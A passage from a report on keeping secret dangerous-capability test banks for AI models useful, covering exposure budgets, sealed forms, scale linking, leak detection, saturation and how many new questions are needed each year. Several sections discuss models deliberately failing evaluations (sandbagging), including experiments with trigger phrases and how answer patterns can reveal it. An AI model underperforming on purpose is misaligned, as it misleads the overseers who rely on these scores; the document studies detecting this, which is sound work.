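Language models can draft questions without a fixed template, and can write reading passages and clinical cases that would be hard to build from interchangeable parts. Duolingo, for example, uses them to draft material for its English test. Exam programmes rarely publish how many of these drafts they keep. In the biomedical set described earlier, which was not an exam, experts dropped only one of 180 machine-drafted questions, though they changed many others.

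Reviewers had checked those 180 questions, but no candidates had tried them, and NAEP's experience suggests that many questions that pass review still fail when tested on candidates. Faster drafting also doesn't increase the number of candidates. Even if a language model wrote 10,000 questions, Saiar's exam could still try only 100 new ones a year on 300 people each.

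## Which exam methods work when the test-taker is an AI model?

Sealed test forms, links between old and new forms, and trials of new questions can all work for AI models if each is adapted. Exposure caps and adaptive selection are less useful because they are designed to protect a question bank from thousands of candidates who each see a small part of it. An AI developer, however, may keep every question its models answer and return for another test within months.

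### Counting exposure by developer

Most people take an exam once or twice and forget much of it. A custodian of dangerous-capability questions tests model after model from the same few developers, which may have complete logs of earlier tests. If a question leaks to one developer, it can enter the training data of every later model from that developer. It can also reach other developers through a public web page or a shared supplier of training data.

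Exposure rate, the share of test-takers who see a question, doesn't suit a test with so few test-takers. With five developers, each one that sees a question adds 20 percentage points to its exposure rate, so under the common exam ceiling of 20%, no two developers could ever be given the same question.

Counting model runs would also be a misleading way to measure how exposed the items are. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 items, five times each. The models produce 10,000 answers, but the developer's log contains the same 100 questions after the first run as after the last. A model carries no memory from one run to the next, so the repeats mostly make the scores more precise. The custodian needs to count how many developers have received each item and record when each one received it.

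A model can't have trained on a question that arrived after its training ended. If the models can't look anything up, a custodian can use the same set of questions to test every version that the developer finished before seeing them. The developer can prove that a version hasn't changed since then by giving the custodian a hash of its weights before the test. The custodian should still limit how many versions it tests, to prevent cherry-picking.

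### Random draws and sealed forms

Suppose each test draws *n* items at random from a bank of *N*. Each test misses any given item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so after *k* tests the developer has seen an expected share of

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

With a bank of 1,000 items and tests of 100, ten tests reveal 65% of the bank.

A *sealed form* is a fixed set of items that the custodian opens only once for each developer. The same bank would fill ten sealed forms with no items in common. The table compares the two methods for one developer.

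| Test | Random draws: share of the test already seen | Random draws: share of the bank seen afterwards | Sealed forms: share of the test already seen | Sealed forms: share of the bank seen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2nd | 10% | 19% | 0% | 20% |
| 5th | 34% | 41% | 0% | 50% |
| 10th | 61% | 65% | 0% | 100% |

Sealed forms use up the bank faster, but every question on them is new to the developer. If each test is instead drawn at random from the whole bank, most of the questions on the tenth test have already appeared on earlier ones. In the worst case, the developer has trained its latest model on all of those repeated questions, and a model that would otherwise score 50% scores about 81%.

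Drawing questions at random gives the same protection as using sealed forms, provided the custodian excludes every question the developer has already received. Preparing the forms in advance also lets specialists match them for topic and difficulty.

Exam controls such as the Sympson-Hetter method limit how many different people see an item, but a developer who returns often can still collect the whole item bank over repeated tests. Adaptive selection without such controls may be worse than random selection, because successive models of similar ability will tend to get the same highly informative items.

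Dividing a small question bank into sealed forms makes scores less precise, because each form has fewer items. A score near 50% on a single test of all 279 items in SecureBio's second virology set has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. If the set were divided into three sealed forms of 93 items, the margin on each would be about ten points.

### Running an exposure budget

An *exposure budget* limits how often, and to whom, a custodian may show an item before retiring it. A simple version allows one scored use per developer:

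1. The custodian divides new items into matched forms and keeps them offline.
2. The developer supplies a hash of each model version it wants to test.
3. The custodian opens one form and records the date, the items and whether the developer also received the answer key.
4. The form is now spent for that developer. Other developers may take it for a fixed period, perhaps three months.
5. At the end of the period, or at once if there are signs of a leak, the custodian retires the form for everyone.

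The fixed period limits the time in which a question can pass from one developer to another. ETS planned to start the GRE everywhere at the same moment for the same reason. AI developers release their models on different days, so the custodian has to compromise on the period's length. A shorter period is safer, but more developers will miss it and need a form of their own.

Withdrawing questions for a time before reusing them, as the GMAT does, offers little protection against AI developers, because questions recorded in a developer's logs stay there. A custodian could instead pass each form of the test from one developer to the next over several years. But this would keep more forms in circulation for longer, giving each more time to leak, and developers tested in the same month would get different questions.

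If the test runs inside a secure enclave, the developer doesn't receive the questions, so the custodian can deduct less from the budget. The custodian should still deduct something, because the developer receives scores.

Retired forms remain useful. Developers can practise on the harmless ones, and testers can use them to compare old and new scores.

### Linking old and new forms

If a model scores 60% on one form of an exam and 55% on the next, it may have become less able, or the second form may be harder. Exam designers usually distinguish these explanations with *anchor items*, a small set of questions that appears in both forms. If a different group takes each form, and the second group does equally well on the anchor items but worse on the rest, the second form's other questions are probably harder.

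With AI models, anchor items, which are repeated from the previous form, conflict with the rule of showing each item to a developer only once. If 20 of a form's 100 items are anchors, the developer has already seen a fifth of the test. Leaked anchors can also distort the scores on all the other items. If a new model is no more able than the last but has memorised the anchors, its high score on them makes it look more able. Because it does no better than the last model on the fresh items, those items then look harder than they are, and the linked score wrongly shows an improvement.

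Analysts screen anchors before using them. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) presents a method for banks that change from one period to the next. The method drops any anchor whose statistical estimates haven't settled in either period. This catches unreliable estimates, but a leaked item can have stable estimates, so the custodian needs a separate check for leaks.

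Using models to link the forms is safer. An open-weight model that answered one form in 2025 can answer another in 2027 with exactly the same ability, which no human candidate could do. The custodian can run both forms on a group of these frozen models, on its own machines, without showing any developer an item twice. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used shared models to put separately analysed parts of large benchmarks on one scale.

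A common method matches the average and the spread of the shared models' abilities:

θ(old scale) = *A* × θ(new scale) + *B*

*A* is the standard deviation of the shared models' abilities on the old scale divided by that on the new scale, and *B* is the shift that then makes their averages equal. Suppose the shared models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, and −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. Then *A* is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and *B* is 0 − 1.25 × (−0.5) = 0.625. A new model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 1.25 × 1.0 + 0.625 = 1.875 on the old one.

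When only a few models have taken both versions of a test, the link between the two sets of scores is rough. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Seven models had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of the test. In Costa's fit, if one model's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1 (95% confidence interval about 2.0 to 2.6).

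The two versions may therefore stretch the scale differently, so adding a constant to the old results would be wrong. With seven shared models, only a distortion of about 25% or more could be reliably detected. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 shared models for METR's test, and 23 for a similar link between two general-knowledge tests. Fewer would be needed if they were chosen from across the range of ability, so a custodian should keep weak and middling models as well as strong ones.

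### Trying out new questions on models

Exam programmes run short of candidates for pretesting, and custodians of AI tests have a similar shortage of suitable models. Open-weight models on an offline machine can attempt a draft item thousands of times without leaking it. Their answers can reveal an unclear question, a broken grader or a wrong answer key. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent work that uses item response theory to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous items.

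Measuring an item's difficulty and discrimination is harder, because the number of different models matters more than the number of attempts, and models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes. If 30 models come from six families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as ten unrelated models. For an item that half of them solve, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 31 percentage points, compared with about 18 for 30 unrelated models and six for an ordinary exam's 300 candidates.

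*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable the estimates can be even with many models. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight public safety benchmarks, which mostly test refusals and truthfulness, then split the models in half and analysed each half separately. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, they kept 38%. Statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A custodian with 20 or 30 models would need such assumptions even more.

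The second limit is that the models a custodian can safely use are usually weaker than the ones it wants to test. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted models' scores on whole benchmarks from a tenth of the questions, using 30 other models to choose the questions and fit the prediction. When those 30 were similar in ability to the models under test, the researchers' best method had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. When they used only models from the weaker half and tested the strongest 30%, the error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for a plain random sample of questions.

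One statistical method, based partly on item response theory, failed less badly in that harder case, with an error of 4.3 points. Errors were much smaller for models from a new family than for models of higher ability. When Bowyer and colleagues left an entire family out of the 30 models and tested their best method on it, the error stayed at about 1.9 points.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* is somewhat more encouraging. It used 2,998 models released before May 2024 to analyse a science test, then tested 322 later models. In its most precise setting, its predictions of the later models' accuracy were off by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 when models were split at random. But no custodian could assemble 2,998 models of near-frontier ability, and many of the later models may have been no stronger than the earlier ones.

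A custodian should therefore treat early difficulty estimates as provisional and score a frontier model mainly by its plain share of correct answers. After each test, the custodian can update the estimates with the new model's results. It should leave a developer's own results out of the statistics used to score that developer's models, since a model that deliberately fails certain questions would make them look harder. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) follows this rule when it selects questions that work similarly for different model families. It divides the developers into two groups and uses each group's answers to choose the questions for the other.

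### A leak or real progress?

The average ability of human exam candidates changes slowly, so a sudden rise in correct answers to an old question suggests that it has leaked. Successive AI models are expected to improve, so a new model may do much better on every old question without having seen any of them. Results on old questions alone therefore can't distinguish a leak from a real improvement.

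Fresh twins can help. Real progress should raise a model's score on the old items and their twins alike, while a leak should raise it mainly on the old items. Frozen older models need to answer both sets too, in case the twins are harder. Here is an invented example:

| | Old items | Fresh twins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen older model | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| New model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

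The twins appear to be four points harder, so a leak could explain the remaining 11 points. Nine points of the new model's 20-point rise also appear on the twins, so they probably reflect real progress.

Such estimates need many items. With 200 pairs and independent results, the 95% margin of error on the 11-point estimate would be about ±14 points, so the apparent leak could be due to chance. Matching each item with its own twin and averaging over several frozen models would narrow the margin.

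Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this kind of comparison on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. For each model, they subtracted its score on reworded questions from its score on the originals, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model. The remaining gap averaged 18.7 points after training on the original test questions and was −1.2 points after training only on legitimate practice questions.

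The check needed a clean model for comparison. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, because the rewording had made them harder. Without that comparison, the drop would have been mistaken for widespread leaks.

The method flagged between 62% and 75% of the models trained on the original test questions, depending on the training, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. It flagged none of the models trained on reworded questions, but those models scored 33.4 points lower on newly generated questions than on the reworded ones. This drop is good evidence for writing twin questions with new facts.

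Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models by their scores on original, reworded and newly generated questions. The rankings barely changed. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the original ranking agreed with the reworded one at 0.997 and with the new one at 0.972. This is reassuring for choosing the best model, but it helps much less with judging whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. A leak that raises every model's score by ten points leaves the ranking intact and may still put a harmless model above the threshold.

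A twin is probably easiest to write alongside the original, while the specialist still has the details in mind. The custodian can then keep it sealed until a suspicious score appears. Not every item needs a twin, but the custodian should randomly choose which items get one, since an unrepresentative sample could miss a leak.

### What adaptive testing saves

Several recent studies show that an adaptive test can reproduce a model's result on a large benchmark using a small fraction of the questions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 38 models on a medical question bank. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six safety benchmarks, including WMDP's 1,273 public biology questions. The table compares their results with those of two studies described above.

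| Study | Question bank | Questions used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* | HellaSwag, an everyday-reasoning test with 5,600 items | 41 on average | Average error of 2.0 percentage points, against 2.4 for 100 random items |
| *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing* | Medical knowledge | 1.3% of the bank | Correlation of 0.988 with the full result |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Three safety benchmarks | About 10 | Error 18 to 34% lower than with ten random items |
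| Spagliardi and colleagues | WMDP biology | 78 | Rank agreement of 0.90, against 0.86 for 78 random items |

The medical correlation shows that the short test reproduces the full test's result. Both results used item difficulties estimated from human candidates, so the correlation doesn't show that questions that are hard for people are equally hard for models.

Adaptive selection's advantage over random selection also shrinks as the test gets longer. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection at 50 questions on five of the eight benchmarks. On WMDP, the adaptive test was still slightly ahead at 234 questions, by 0.92 to 0.91. A dangerous-capability form will usually have 50 to 300 questions, so the custodian would gain little from adaptive selection.

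Adaptive testing mainly saves computing time, which matters if a developer wants to check every training snapshot. The custodian still has to pay for writing the whole bank, because someone must write and analyse all 1,273 questions before the software can choose the best 78. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the item statistics describe the models in the study and aren't permanent properties of the questions. They suggest running the full benchmark when it is small or when testers need it only once.

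Adaptive tests also give different models different questions, which makes results difficult to compare directly or reproduce, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks. An official deciding on safeguards would probably find two models' scores easier to trust if both had answered the same questions.

Item response theory has uses besides adaptive selection. According to Costa, CAISI has used it with fixed software tools and computing budgets to compare models across tests.

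A model's pattern of answers can also help reveal deliberate failure. A model that fails easy questions but solves hard ones has an unlikely pattern, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be extremely cautious, either on every question, only on certain topics, or only after a trigger phrase. With a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of normal models, checking for unlikely patterns caught at least 80% of the cases limited to certain topics or a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the cases that covered every question. Also comparing the model with its earlier ability raised detection to between 94% and 97%.

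This experiment studied refusals by models that were following an instruction. A developer could train a model to fail in a more natural pattern, and a new model has no earlier results to compare against. An unusual pattern is therefore a good reason to test further, but a normal pattern doesn't rule out deliberate failure.

### Machine-written and templated questions

Language models can add to the supply of questions, but the acceptance rates given earlier, over 99% for the biomedical set and about 11% for the financial one, aren't comparable. The biomedical rate leaves out the weaker drafts that software removed before the experts saw them, while the financial rate counts such drafts.

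Acceptance also doesn't show that a question measures the right ability. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, warns that generated questions may cover a skill poorly or measure irrelevant factors, and that researchers rarely check for this. Xiao and Cheng's rank agreement of 0.972 suggests that newly generated questions can rank models much as the originals do, but they tested school maths, science and general knowledge, where correct answers are easier to check than in laboratory virology.

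Related models may also share the drafting model's misconceptions and choose the same wrong answers it marked as correct, so specialists still need to answer machine-written questions without seeing the answer key.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes how to add machine-made items while keeping the old scale. The method starts with a fixed set of items that combine basic requests with various techniques, and uses a panel of models to measure each item's difficulty. If a later model is too strong or too weak for that set, software generates new items near the model's limit and places them on the same scale. A custodian could use this approach for cyber challenges, where a program can check the answer.

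Templates need their own exposure rule. Since one version can give away the rest, the custodian should charge the whole template to the budget.

The rule can be looser when a task has no trick to memorise. In ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, an agent must design DNA pieces for a particular sequence. A model that has learned to do this for any sequence has the ability, even if it learned from earlier versions of the task. Custodians can reuse this kind of task with new inputs more safely than they can reuse a question with one surprising answer.

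### Tasks that scale in difficulty

Testers can make the program-rebuilding benchmark MirrorCode harder by choosing larger programs. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, 22 public and three private, ranging from small utilities to large language tools. Agents can rebuild each public program in any of six programming languages, which gives 132 tasks.

For each target, hundreds to thousands of test cases compare the agent's program with the original. Epoch AI draws these cases from the original program's tests, real data and model-assisted generation. It hides an average of 34% of them from the agent, so the agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every case.

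Adamczewski, the MirrorCode engineer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the design could in principle extend to the largest software projects, which have tens of millions of lines of code. The largest targets so far have about 100,000 lines. Even so, models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% (Import AI, *The bitter lesson for robotics*, 2026). Larger programs can keep the test hard for longer, but someone has to add them quickly.

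Tasks of this kind shift much of the cost from writing the test to running it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer two to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program took 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard uses 30 tasks with three attempts at each, so testing one model would cost about $22,600 at $251 per attempt, or $234,000 at $2,600 per attempt.

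Scalable tasks can also leak. Most of the target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI's check suggests that memorisation was not the main factor in the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation helped. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorised. A custodian could commission private programs, but would then lose the savings from using existing ones.

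AI can speed up building new tests, but probably not enough to remove the need for specialists. If Adamczewski's guess of a twofold speed-up also held for writing biosecurity questions, the total time in the high-cost case, with eight hours of writing and four of review, would fall from 12 hours to eight. Even if AI drafted questions instantly, the four hours of review would remain, and poor drafts would make the review take longer.

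A shortage of ideas also limits the supply of questions, as Burnham found with FrontierMath's unsolved problems. A biosecurity custodian needs someone to identify a step that would hold an attacker back and write a question about it that has a defensible answer. Burnham suggests releasing a few hard tasks first to see whether models can already solve them. A custodian could do this privately by testing models on ten questions on a new topic before paying specialists to write a hundred.

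## How long does a question stay useful if it never leaks?

Tests with a known history have stayed useful for six months to two years before models outgrew them or their makers replaced them. A test that measures only whether models match human experts can be out of date when it comes out, as the first Virology Capabilities Test was. Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent this, because models also outgrow them by getting better at the subject.

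Questions can also be too hard to be useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a very bad model and an even worse one both score 0%, so the test can't separate them. A test is informative only while models score between 0% and 100%, and Ho and colleagues found that models usually pass through that range too fast for anyone to study long-run trends.

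### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used tests of language models. They call a test saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but not near that ceiling, they call the test stagnated, since a new kind of model may later score higher. Their definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, because models can all beat people and still differ from one another.

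Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected on a test of that size:

error = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] ÷ √*n*}

index = e^(−(gap ÷ error)²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, the gap is the difference between them, and *n* is the number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index high if it is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9.

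On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, which gives an error of 3.4 percentage points. The one-point gap is 0.30 times the error, so the index is e^(−0.09), or 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the error 9.3, so the index is only 0.22.

The usual formula for the error divides by *n* instead of its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate the results. With the usual formula, the error on MATH-500 is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which counts as low. With the square root, 29 of the 60 tests were saturated. When the researchers switched all 60 to the usual formula, only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands, although the order of the tests changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing tests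 than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

### Age, expert writers and secrecy

Older tests were more saturated, even after the researchers controlled for the tests' other properties. Popular tests were also more saturated, but mainly because they were older. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap when *n* is larger.

Akhtar and colleagues also report that expert-written tests resist saturation better than other tests. The two groups of tests differed in age, though, which may explain some of the advantage.

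In the study, private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to show whether secrecy extends a test's life. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true share of private tests that are saturated could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also included no biosecurity or hacking tests and left out tests with images, such as the full virology set.

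Results on one secret biology set show that secrecy does not guarantee that questions stay useful. When Reflection AI ran the July 2026 version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on 13 open-weight models, the top five scored between 60% and 61%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives an index above 0.99 for these scores, and the usual error formula still gives 0.98.

It is hard to say whether models have saturated this test or only stopped improving on it, because nobody knows how high a score is possible. Under the all-or-nothing scoring rule, one mistake in the answer key spoils the whole item. If each item has seven statements and the key is right for 98% of statements, it is completely right for about 87% of items. If the key is right for 93% of statements, that falls to 60% of items, which is about what these models score. Specialists would have to audit the key to find out how much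 higher scores could go.

### How long have well-known tests lasted?

On Epoch AI's podcast, the host said that most tests now saturate within months and that really good ones may last a year or two. Burnham's example of a long-lived test, GPQA, came out before today's reasoning models, and Burnham thinks it became saturated only in the winter of 2025.

FrontierMath lasted almost as long. The best models started below 2% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces OpenAI's more exact figures: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

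Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. The Next Web (2026) quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

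| Test | Released | Secret items? | Position in 2026 | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | No | Saturated | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Most, but OpenAI had access to many | Best model at 97.6% on the hardest tier | About 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not in the main set of 2,500 | Low saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' data | Not over in that data |
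| Virology Capabilities Test, first version | April 2025 | Yes | Replaced in July | 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Some | Best model at 99.9% | About 6 months |

These lifetimes end in different ways. GPQA stopped separating the best models, while SecureBio replaced the virology test before any model came near 100%. In Vellum's table, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, so the test could still rank those models, but it had almost no room left to measure a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

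Humanity's Last Exam may not stay useful for as long as its index suggests. The best model in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored about 38%, judging by their error figure. When Ansari and colleagues removed or corrected the exam's faulty physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's physics score rose by about 31 points, so much of the apparent room for improvement came from bad questions.

The public tests may have lost value partly through leaks, so a secret set of the same quality as GPQA might last longer than two years. On the other hand, the table measures useful life from release, while writers judge difficulty against the models available when they start. If a set takes six months to write, models have six months to improve before anyone uses it.

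### When does a threshold test stop being useful?

A developer deciding on safeguards often needs to know whether a model is above a fixed level, and a test can show this long before it saturates. Anthropic considers a score on the virology test notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test, reports that OpenAI's o3 already scored 43.8%. On questions matched to the experts' own specialties, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop the test. Even so, the best model was far above the experts' average from the start.

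Models had probably passed the experts about a year earlier. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold over that period, to about twice the experts' score. If it had risen at a steady rate, the best model would have overtaken the experts in the first half of 2024, but this date is rough because real progress comes in jumps.

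By 2026 the virology test could no longer rank Anthropic's best models reliably. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% with Anthropic's older test software, but with the updated software Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. All four scores were at least twice the experts' average, so the choice of software did not change the conclusion about the threshold.

Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that conclusion either. Reflection AI's Beam scored 52% on the second version's text-only questions, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the margin to about 6.7 points, but Beam would still be far above the experts.

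The existing biology questions are becoming less useful even for ruling out dangerous capabilities in weaker models. Meta's Code World Model roughly matched the experts on both the virology and the pathogen test. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts' 31% on the pathogen test, and the lowest score was 48.3%.

New items are more useful where models are close to a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for its two long virology tasks is 0.80, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. A few more tasks of that kind could show whether the model is really above the threshold, while hundreds more short virology questions would add almost nothing.

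A threshold test can also stay useful longer than a ranking test. Suppose every leading model scores between 5% and 8% on a test where the danger level is 50%. The test can barely separate the models, but an official can clearly see that all of them score far below the danger level.

### Agentic tasks and trials with people

Once models clearly beat experts on written questions, testers need to find out whether the models' knowledge would help someone do harm. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe how SecureBio moved in this direction by building tests for AI agents. They say it is an open question how scores on these tests translate into real-world risk.

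Agentic tasks also become too easy as models improve. In ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, three of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested succeeded in every completed attempt. Eleven of the 13 solved each of the ten versions at least once in three attempts.

For its higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic uses a task in which the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better ones. The sequences are unpublished, and the company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 people since 2018. Mythos 5.1 already matches the top human performers. Anthropic has started reporting two more measures, including accuracy on the best 5% of sequences, because they separate recent models more clearly. Changing the scoring like this can keep a test useful for longer without new items.

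Testers sometimes retire a task that models still find hard. Anthropic plans to drop a DNA screening task because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in a laboratory. On that task, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets.

Trials with people bear more directly on real harm, but small ones are imprecise. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

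Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The results fit that conclusion, but ten people per model are too few to rule out a rarer effect. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, all ten people in a group would still fail about 35% of the time.

### What can a saturated test still show?

Burnham thinks people worry too much about saturation and writes that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". Even a test that models ace on release day is useful, Burnham argues, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say saturation on a valid test may mean models have mastered the task.

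This is a good argument for keeping old tests. The virology results are part of the evidence that Anthropic's models may have crossed CB-1, and they remain so even though new models no longer score much higher. A custodian can also run the old questions cheaply on a new developer's model, or use them to check whether a strong developer's latest model has suddenly become worse, which might mean it is failing deliberately. These uses don't require many new questions of the same kind.

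The argument also depends on the test being valid. In slides about its saturation study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) calls saturation on a flawed test the worst case, because people may wrongly think a question about models' abilities is settled. It also warns that governments often can't update official lists of tests as fast as the tests go out of date. A rule that names a particular question set could therefore keep developers running it for years after it stops affecting decisions.

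### What share of a bank do models outgrow each year?

Dividing 12 by a test's useful life in months gives the share of items a custodian would have to replace each year. That share is 50% for GPQA, which stayed useful for two years, and 55% for FrontierMath, which stayed useful for 22 months. It is 80% for the virology test, which lasted 15 months, though SecureBio may have kept some of the old items in the new version. At ARC-AGI-3's pace, a custodian would have to replace the whole bank twice a year.

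Scores on the first virology test suggest a slower rate for biology. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, and about a year and a half later the best score among Anthropic's models was 59%. Models learned to solve another 15% of the items in that time, or roughly 10% a year. The two scores come from different testers, so the real change could be somewhat larger or smaller.

Hacking tests may lose their usefulness faster. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its next leading model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests a similar skill, so a harder set can still leave plenty of room for improvement.

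For planning, a custodian could assume that each year 10 to 50% of the questions in a biology bank and 50 to 100% of those in a cyber bank will become too easy for models. Both ranges are very uncertain. The low figure for biology is based on two scores from a single test, and the high figure is based on GPQA, which is public and only partly about biology. The cyber range is based on one jump in performance between two models and on how long maths and reasoning tests have stayed useful.

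The rate will also vary from year to year. Burnham points to three sudden improvements that made many tests too easy: GPT-4, reasoning models and, most recently, coding agents. A bank that loses an average of 30% of its useful items a year might lose 5% in a year without a sudden improvement and most of the rest after the next one.

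## How many new questions are needed each year?

One question bank shared by all testers would need about 1,000 new questions a year. Giving each leading developer an unseen set of questions at every major release would take about 16,000. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, so both figures are original calculations, and several of their inputs are assumptions.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, treats the replacement of old tests as a general pattern but gives no rate. It argues that measuring the rate would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories and estimates of uncertainty. Esposito and Zhang model a test's validity next year as what remains of this year's validity plus what new investment adds, but they don't estimate either quantity.

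### How many items does one test need?

The number depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose the items are *independent*, meaning that a model's result on one item gives no hint about its result on another beyond its general ability. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* items is then

√[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

On a 200-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way.

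An official usually wants to know whether a model is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model would score 60% on an endless supply of similar questions. The test should have an 80% chance of showing that the model is above the threshold, with the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of items needed is

*n* = [(1.96√[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] + 0.84√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

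where *p*₀ is the threshold and *p*₁ is the true score. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In this example the formula gives [(0.98 + 0.41) ÷ 0.10]², or about 194 items, which is why the estimates below use forms of 200.

| True score, against a threshold of 50% | Independent items | Five items per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 103 |
| 60% | 194 | 427 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,722 |
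| 52% | About 4,900 | About 10,800 |

Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Detecting a small difference between two models also requires many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions if both models answer the same ones. With sealed forms, successive models answer different questions, so each would need about 1,450 on Miller's assumptions.

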